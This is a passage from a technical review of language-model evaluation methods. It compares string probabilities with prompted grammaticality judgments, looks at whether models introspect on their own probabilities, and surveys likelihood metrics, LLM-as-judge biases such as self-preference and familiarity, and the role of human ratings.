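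The ranking was different on Chinese sentence pairs. String probability beat the Yes/No question in five of six models, and the hybrid was best in all six. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite in Mandarin, so neither string probability nor the Yes/No question has a general advantage in Chinese.

The methods also make different mistakes. The Yes/No question was more accurate on subject-verb agreement in most models, and the hybrid was more accurate on quantifiers. Accuracy on the Yes/No question hardly depended on which sentence had more tokens, whereas the hybrid did worse when the grammatical sentence was longer. Combining several runs of both methods by vote raised Qwen2's accuracy to 90.2%. If one method were just a noisier version of the other, we would expect combining them to help less.

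### Emphasis and random symbols

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much larger advantage for asking the model when testing sentence stress, which BLiMP doesn't cover. English speakers stress different words depending on what they want to convey. Both of the following sentences are good on their own, but in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd.

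Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, covering six kinds of context, and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The tests used 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The string-probability method scored each sentence as the model's reply to the question. The forced-choice method showed the model the question and both sentences, in both orders, and the Yes/No method showed it one sentence at a time.

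String probability was above chance in all 17 models, and in the small models it was clearly better than either kind of prompt. But forced choice gave the three best results, with 95.3% and 91.7% in Gemma 4 31B under two wordings and 91.3% in Qwen3.5 27B. In the Gemma model, both wordings beat string probability by a wide margin in all six kinds of context.

Without the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contain some hints about the answer, but far too few to explain these scores. The reversal was not universal, since forced choice was significantly better in five of the 34 comparisons (17 models with two wordings each).

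Pasternak's explanation is that chat models rarely put a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the conversation so far. String probabilities therefore measure text the model would hardly ever write, which makes the result less reliable. In a forced choice, the emphasis is already in the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have produced it.

Each sentence in a pair has one emphasised word, so if the model gives bold type a low probability everywhere, the effect cancels out of the margin. It distorts the margin only if it varies with the position or the word. Suppose the question raises the log-probability of emphasis on "senator" by 2 nats relative to emphasis on "book", but the model gives an opening bold tag a log-probability 3 nats lower after "to the" than after "gave a", whatever the question. The margin is then 2 − 3 = −1 nat, and the model gets the pair wrong.

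The second experiment used even stranger marks. Pasternak generated ten random strings of three to five symbols and put one before the emphasised word and its mirror image after it, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". No model can have learned from its training data that these strings mark emphasis. If string probability does worse because the style is unfamiliar, its accuracy should fall further than that of forced choice.

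Accuracy fell more with string probability than with forced choice in nearly every model. Forced choice was significantly better in 12 comparisons, up from five in the first experiment. String probability had often started with higher accuracy, which left more room for a drop, but the difference remained when Pasternak controlled for accuracy in the first experiment. String probability also stayed above chance in all 17 models, so what the models have learned about emphasis isn't limited to familiar marks.

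The Yes/No results complicate the explanation. That method also puts the symbols in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to write them, yet accuracy fell to roughly chance, a significantly larger drop than for string probability after the same control. A method can therefore fail even when the model only has to read the symbols. Pasternak thinks that seeing both sentences side by side may matter more, or that the Yes/No prompts were badly worded. Two sentences that differ only in where the symbols are placed may also show the model what the symbols are for. A more direct test would use the symbols a few times earlier in the conversation and then measure string probability again. If accuracy recovers, the unfamiliar style was the problem.

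Forced choice beat the Yes/No question in Pasternak's results but lost to it in the BLiMP results of Ide and colleagues. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order, so a preference for "A" or "B" caused errors. Pasternak used both orders, which cancelled the effect of that preference.

### Whether the answer is a report on the probabilities

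High accuracy doesn't mean that a model's answers come from the same knowledge as its probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. String probability was more accurate in models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate above that. But the two methods often disagreed about which sentence in a pair was grammatical. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If each method were 85% accurate, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance and on about 81% with a kappa of 0.25.

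Song and colleagues then tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should match its own margins better than they match those of a very similar model. Some prompts asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce. The best comparison came from versions of the OLMo model that differed only in the random order of their training data, along with others of a different size. Across all the pairs, the answers correlated at about 0.36 with both the model's own margins and those of the other versions.

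They found the same in the simpler task of choosing the next word, even for random strings of words with no right answer. They conclude that the prompted answers contain knowledge of language, but that there is no evidence the model gets it by using its own probabilities.

The researchers acknowledge that this is a null result, and a difference is hard to detect between nearly identical models. If two versions' margins correlate at 0.95 and a model's answers depend only on its own margins, we would expect the answers to correlate at 0.36 with its own margins and 0.34 with the other version's, which are hard to tell apart. The less similar models are more informative. Their margins matched the answers slightly better than their similarity would predict, the opposite of what special access would produce.

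Other experiments have found that models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained on the same facts about their behaviour. They had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their answers, and they predicted some properties of long replies no better than if they had always guessed the most common behaviour. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage in self-prediction without special training (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming the fifth word of a reply before writing it.

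Song and colleagues object that a model is always most similar to itself, so it may predict itself well for the same reason it predicts close relatives well. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with a range of other models, not with near-copies, so their result doesn't rule this out. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do predict themselves better, because the predicting and predicted models share the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show that they monitor their own processing.

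Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. Someone who reads a thermometer to find out whether they have a fever fails this test, because anyone else could read it just as reliably. Song and colleagues had four models write a sentence and then guess whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always guessed "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

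### Competence, production and comprehension

Hu and Levy suggest treating string probabilities as a model's competence, meaning what it knows about the language, and its answers to prompts as performance, which can fall short for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. They discuss an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Katzir says that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but that more time doesn't help a language model. His claim about time is hard to maintain now that models improve their answers by reasoning first.

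The emphasis experiment is a more serious problem for Hu and Levy's view. If string probability fully measured competence, a model's answers could not be much more accurate than its probabilities, but Gemma 4's were. A defender could reply that the answers rely on facts about English from the model's training text, as a person might know the rules of a language without speaking it well. High accuracy on the questions would then be weak evidence about the knowledge the model uses to write.

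Pasternak proposes instead that both methods measure knowledge of language, with string probability closer to production and prompting closer to comprehension. A model has to interpret its input as well as continue it, and it may use different knowledge for each. On this view, the two methods can give different results without either being wrong.

The analogy is loose, because a model also reads a sentence while the program scores it. String probability uses the predictions made before each word, while a prompted judgment uses a prediction made after the whole sentence. By then, the model can have information that its word-by-word predictions don't express. Li and Kim's probes found such information about grammar. No study here shows that prompted answers use the same information, but their finding makes Pasternak's view more plausible than the idea that the answers are merely recalled facts.

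The right method depends on the claim an evaluator wants to test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model tends to write "Every child have studied" should use string probability, even if the model correctly answers a question about the sentence. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model could correct a student's essay should ask it for a judgment. A claim that the model has *not* learned the rule needs failures on both methods, preferably with several prompts and with sentences in a style the model might plausibly write.

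## Scoring generated text: likelihood metrics, LLM judges and human ratings

Minimal pairs and multiple-choice questions supply two or more texts to compare, but an evaluator grading a summary or a translation often has only one text and no answer key. They can compute the text's log-probability, prompt an LLM judge to rate it, or pay people to rate it. Researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard and check how closely the other two methods agree with them.

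### Predicting one text from another

Likelihood metrics score a summary by putting the article in the model's context and computing the summary's log-probability with teacher forcing. Without the article in the context, the log-probability does not measure whether the summary fits it. BARTScore (2021) uses BART-large, a small model fine-tuned for the task. GPTScore (2024) uses a general GPT model with no fine-tuning.

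Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffScore*, explain what each variant of such a score should capture. The log-probability of the summary alone should reflect its fluency, and its log-probability given the article should reflect its faithfulness. The log-probability of the article given the summary, called the reverse score, should reflect how much of the article the summary covers. Here are three summaries of an article about a bridge, with invented scores in nats:

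| Summary | Alone | Given the article | PMI | Article given the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge will close for six months of repairs. | −40 | −14 | +26 | −314 |
| The council met on Monday. | −18 | −9 | +9 | −331 |
| It will be sunny today. | −15 | −16 | −1 | −341 |

The score given the article is highest for the sentence about the council, which is true and short but nearly useless. PMI and the reverse score both rank the first summary highest. They agree because, by Bayes' theorem, PMI equals the reverse score minus the log-probability of the article alone, which is −340 for all three summaries. Real models satisfy this only roughly, because they estimate the two scores from different inputs. Both scores can also be exploited, because a "summary" that copies the whole article makes the article almost certain and gets the highest possible score.

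Lai and colleagues tested whether PMI separates relevance from fluency. They altered summaries from SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries rated by experts, to make some fluent but irrelevant and others relevant but clumsy. With BARTScore's left-to-right model, PMI was −0.26 for the irrelevant summaries and +2.27 for the clumsy ones. With their own metric, DiffScore, it was +0.11 and +1.77. The gap was wider with the left-to-right model, although they present this separation as something such models cannot achieve.

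For a peer review there is no article to summarize and no correct answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, get around this by using a second review of the same paper. Their metric, GEM, works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a uniform style, so that shared phrasing doesn't affect the result.
2. A small Llama model computes the log-probability of the second review, once with the first review in the context and once without it.
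3. The difference is the PMI, and its average over many papers estimates the mutual information between the reviews.

If the first reviewer noticed a real flaw, the second may have noticed it too, and the first review then makes the second more predictable. The second review can be poor, as long as it contains some independent information about the paper. Xu and colleagues prove that degrading a review cannot raise its average score, except through error in the model's probabilities.

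Two reviews of the same paper also share its topic, which anyone could get from the abstract. A variant called GEM-S puts the abstract in both contexts, so a review gets credit only for information that isn't in the abstract. This can change the ranking. Several large models beat the average human reviewer on GEM, but human reviewers ranked first when the context also included the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated.

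### Agreement with human ratings

DiffScore hides a random part of the text and has a model predict the hidden tokens from the words on both sides, rather than from left to right. It then averages their log-probabilities over many random choices of what to hide. Lai and colleagues compared it with other metrics on translations into English from seven languages (the WMT19 set), on summaries, and on sentences written from structured data. The table shows the average agreement with human ratings.

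| Metric | Translation | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.343 | 0.273 | 0.207 |
| BARTScore | 0.342 | 0.519 | 0.240 |
| GPTScore | 0.312 | 0.477 | 0.208 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4 as judge) | 0.306 | 0.460 | 0.245 |
| DiffScore, not fine-tuned | 0.345 | 0.528 | 0.245 |
| DiffScore, fine-tuned | 0.356 | 0.544 | 0.310 |

The translation figures are Kendall correlations, which are the share of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.342 means they agree on 67% of pairs, and 0.356 means 68%. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words and uses no probabilities, does as well as BARTScore here. For translation, all these metrics compare the candidate with a reference translation, which someone has to write first.

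The low figure for the GPT-4 judge may be partly noise. Its seven results, one per language, are all multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from 100 pairs. No other metric's results follow this pattern. If the judge was tested on only 100 pairs per language, its average has a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the gap between its average and BARTScore's.

The average for summaries mixes several kinds of correlation and one accuracy score, so it is only a rough guide. It also hides opposite results on two sets of news summaries. The judge agreed with people better than BARTScore did on SummEval (0.40 against 0.38 on average), but much worse on Newsroom (0.48 against 0.63).

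Lai and colleagues designed DiffScore and ran the comparison themselves. They argue that the fine-tuned version isolates the benefit of predicting from both sides, but DiffScore's 8-billion-parameter model is far larger than BART-large, so size could explain the improvement. The GPTScore results come from GPT-2, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the table doesn't show how likelihood metrics compare with judges built on current models.

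Xu and colleagues used a somewhat newer judge, GPT-4o, to score about 180 reviews that students wrote of each other's project proposals. An instructor had also graded the reviews. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.54 for the judge, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation fell to 0.30.

They also altered reviews of 300 conference papers and measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations.

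| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete the same sentences and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Let GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was more sensitive than GEM to missing sentences, but it rated a review by a model that had never seen the paper above a real reviewer's. The effects of rephrasing and padding are small. GEM's resistance to them may also come less from mutual information than from its first step, in which GPT-4o rewrites every review. It is unclear how much that step contributes, because the results for the version without it list the same three numbers for the deletions and substitution as for the rephrasing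 and padding, presumably a copying error.

How much an LLM judge adds also depends on the judge and the task. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues compared perplexity with prompted ratings on eight datasets that people had rated on 34 criteria. Mistral's perplexity agreed with the human ratings slightly better than its prompted ratings did, even when the prompt contained a full rubric (0.32 against 0.31). Llama-3-70B's prompted ratings agreed better than its perplexity (0.37 against 0.30), and GPT-4-Turbo's prompted ratings agreed best of all (0.47). The results on grammar were similar, in that asking for a judgment worked badly in weak models and well in some strong ones.

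Perplexity scored 0.51 on criteria such as fluency and readability, compared with 0.44 for prompting. It scored only 0.16 on step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, where a wrong step can be written in ordinary English, while ratings with a full rubric scored 0.39.

### Why a probable text need not be a good one

A word with a probability of 0.001 lowers a text's log-probability by 6.9 nats, whether it is a typo or part of a striking image, so the score can't distinguish originality from a mistake. It can't reliably detect falsehood either, because many false statements are common. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) calls perplexity a very loose predictor of practical performance and points out that a model can be confident in a nonsensical answer.

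Parupudi (2025), in *Confidence, Not Perplexity*, had GPT-4o mini answer 99 creative prompts, such as describing the colour blue to a blind person, at a temperature of 0.1 and again at 1.1. The low-temperature answer had the lower perplexity every time, so it would always have received the better grade if perplexity were the measure of quality. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a low temperature makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often. Nobody rated the answers, so the experiment does not show which were better.

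Because of contextual entrainment, a sentence is much more probable the second time it appears. Copying a sentence into a summary therefore usually raises the mean log-probability per token, as does padding with predictable words. Using the total log-probability instead favours the shortest summary.

Xu and colleagues used BARTScore to compute the log-probability of each student's review given another review. These scores correlated with the instructor's grades at −0.51, so reviews with higher grades tended to get lower scores. On the conference reviews, deleting every other sentence raised the score by 0.63 standard deviations. Length probably explains much of this, because a thorough review is longer and makes more specific points that are hard to predict from another review.

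### Ratings from a judge's probabilities

An LLM judge can combine the two approaches by reading the text, as a rater would, and giving its rating as a set of probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains what a single written rating leaves out. Suppose a judge gives two summaries a rating of 4 with probability 0.6. For the first summary the remaining 0.4 is on 5, and for the second it is on 3. Taking the most probable rating gives both a 4. The expected rating separates them:

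expected rating = Σ r · P(r), over all ratings r

It is 4.4 for the first summary and 3.6 for the second. G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, uses this formula.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable a single rating from an LLM judge is. Twelve judges rated the responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70% to 80% of the ratings matched the judge's most common rating for that response, compared with only 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

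Ties were common too. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 preferred. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%.

The expected rating needs one pass, involves no sampling and almost never produces a tie. But breaking ties is useful only if it tends to favor the better response, and a gap between 4.401 and 4.399 could be numerical noise. Girrbach and colleagues compared scores taken from the judge's probabilities with ordinary ratings on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties in the ordinary ratings at random. The probability-based scores were as accurate or better for most judges, by up to 5 percentage points on average, so the probabilities contain some information about which response is better.

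Another method was to ask the judge model whether a response was good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked well for choosing between two responses, but most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded ratings poorly. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, failed with both methods because it didn't follow the new prompts. For such models, a probe trained on the judge's internal activations recovered some of the missing information.

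If a judge puts only half its probability on the rating tokens, the formula gives half the intended rating unless the program first rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" as the first token covers both the worst rating and the best. Finer scales also skew ratings toward round numbers. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for their immediate neighbours, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

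When a provider doesn't return log-probabilities, the evaluator can sample several ratings and average them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on SummEval. Averaging ten ratings on a five-point scale raised the correlation with expert ratings from 0.34 to 0.40, but on a ten-point scale it lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.39. The single ratings used a temperature of 0 and the averaged ones a temperature of 1, so the added randomness may have outweighed the benefit of averaging on the ten-point scale.

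### Judges also favour predictable text

Three studies from 2024 found that LLM judges favoured probable text more than people did, even though a judge doesn't add up log-probabilities and could in principle give improbable text a high rating. The studies tested models that are now old.

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) measures likelihood bias by subtracting the human rating of each text from the judge's rating and correlating the difference with the text's log-probability. A correlation of 0 would mean no likelihood bias. The correlation was 0.38 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 0.17 with Llama-2-13B for sentences written from structured data, and 0.43 and 0.21 for corrections of grammatical errors.

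In the data-to-text task, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). That makes sense, because a sentence's probability is a better guide to its fluency than to whether it reports the right facts. Ohi and colleagues used the total log-probability, which is lower for longer texts, so some of the bias could come from GPT-3.5 scoring long outputs too harshly. They also used Llama's probabilities because they had no access to GPT-3.5's.

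Adding eight examples with especially biased ratings to the prompt, along with the correct human ratings, reduced the bias. On the data-to-text task, this lowered Llama's overall bias from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32.

Stureborg and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4 and called it familiarity bias. They grouped the SummEval summaries by coherence rating and computed each group's average perplexity with a GPT-3 model. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 averaged 8.15, and those it rated 5 averaged 5.34. The difference was much smaller for the experts' ratings, 6.80 against 6.36. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries whose source articles were more predictable, but the experts did not.

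The third study, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), linked this to self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. It used conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 as the judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is the study's measure of bias.

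That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 (89.9%), only 2.3 points more. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer at random 87.6% of the time would get a bias score of 0.75, because it would usually be wrong when people preferred the other answer. The measure therefore mixes favouritism with an inability to predict when people will prefer the weaker model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises a related problem with comparing the ratings a judge gives its own answers and those of others, since a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones.

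Wataoka and colleagues then compared the ratings open models gave to answers with the perplexity those models assigned to them. Most of the models favoured answers with lower perplexity, often more strongly than people did, and most treated their own answers and other models' answers alike when perplexity was equal. The researchers suggest that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, but they couldn't test this on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they had no access to its perplexities.

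Newer evidence supports part of this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments by having judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare the four families' answers to 194 prompts. To control for answer quality, they compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support the same answers got from the other judges. Qwen's answers, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

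Answers from the judge's own family averaged −0.69 nats per token under the judge, compared with −1.38 for other answers, so their tokens were about twice as probable on average. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality and length, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, because answers from related models also resemble each other in style and content, and predictability may simply measure that resemblance well.

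Other results suggest that predictability can't be the whole explanation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine rated it too low, and three were close to neutral. Models usually find their own text predictable, so if predictability determined the ratings, nearly all 20 should have favoured their own output. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log-perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges still preferred certain languages when perplexity was equal.

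Clear criteria don't remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, something a computer can check. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two of the three Gemma models.

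A ratio of 20 could arise without deliberate favouritism. If GPT-5 wrote a faulty program because it misinterpreted the problem, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges the program. Another model's failures are more likely to be mistakes that GPT-5 can detect. The ranking is biased in either case. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points.

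LLM judges can distort comparisons between models and people. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), they tended to rate feedback from LLMs higher than human experts did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower. An evaluation that relied on such a judge would exaggerate the benefit of replacing the assistants with LLMs.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. A vote also won't fix a fault that the judges share. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, more than the 50% expected if the judges had chosen at random. Averaging over both orders cancels this position preference, but it turns each comparison where the winner changed into a tie, discarding any information in the verdicts about the answers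 themselves.

### A rubric with the wrong constraint

A judge can also go wrong because of what the evaluator tells it. Li and colleagues tested this on responses to CORE-100, whose paired scenarios differ by a small edit that removes a hidden constraint. A simple program had already read each choice, and GPT-5.4 then graded 480 of the responses with two different rubrics:

- The shared rubric described the constraint and the tempting wrong answer for the scenario, even when the edit had removed the constraint.
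- The neutral rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the response.

With the neutral rubric, the judge agreed with the program on all 480 responses. With the shared rubric, it agreed on all 360 responses to questions where the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 responses to questions where the constraint didn't apply. Of these 120, 96 were correct, and the judge marked 95 of them wrong.

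We can infer from the numbers that the judge also rejected the 24 incorrect responses, so it failed 119 of the 120. The models had applied a missing constraint in 20% of these responses, but an evaluator who relied on the judge would have estimated 99%. The rubric caused the whole error, because the judge and the responses were the same in both conditions.

This mistake would be easy to make in practice, because the two versions of a scenario share nearly all their text and writing one rubric for both saves work. With the neutral rubric, the judge only had to match a response to an answer it had been given. Its perfect result is therefore good evidence that a judge can recognize which choice a response makes, but not that it could work out the right choice itself.

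A log-probability margin between the two options avoids this error because it doesn't use a rubric. It still requires someone to record that the right answer changes when the couch is replaced with a lamp.

### What human ratings add

Human raters disagree with each other, which limits how well any metric can agree with them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated with the average of three human raters' scores at 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Overall, this was similar to how well the raters agreed with one another. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, even a grader that knew the true quality of every text would correlate with one of them at about 0.55 (√0.3). A low correlation can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that people have no shared standard for the task.

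When rating summaries, different experts agreed with each other more (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) than GPT-4 agreed with itself across repeated ratings (0.59), Stureborg and colleagues found. In the study of model families, Awuni and colleagues hired three researchers to label 400 pairs of answers and excluded one for poor quality. The other two agreed on 266 pairs. Meaningless padding can raise human ratings too, as it did in the earlier experiment from which Xu and colleagues took their meaningless sentences.

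The main advantage of human raters is that their errors come from a different source than the model's. They can reveal that an LLM judge scores text highly because it is familiar, which a second judge with similar training might miss. A small set of human ratings is therefore useful even when a judge or a likelihood metric does most of the grading.

| | Log-probability score | LLM judge | Human ratings |
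|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One pass per text; many samples if the model reasons first | One judgment per text, or two per pair to cover both orders | Highest; Li and colleagues paid $35 an hour and collected five ratings per scenario version |
| Repeatability | Nearly exact for the same prompt and machine | Sampled ratings vary, and the order of the answers can change the winner | Raters disagree, sometimes on most of the scale |
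| What it can score | Any fixed text, if the evaluator can get its token probabilities | Any text, including refusals and long answers | Any text, though specialist subjects need experts |
| Characteristic error | Gives predictable text a high score and original text a low one | Overrates familiar text and follows a faulty rubric | Noise, fatigue and a weakness for padding |
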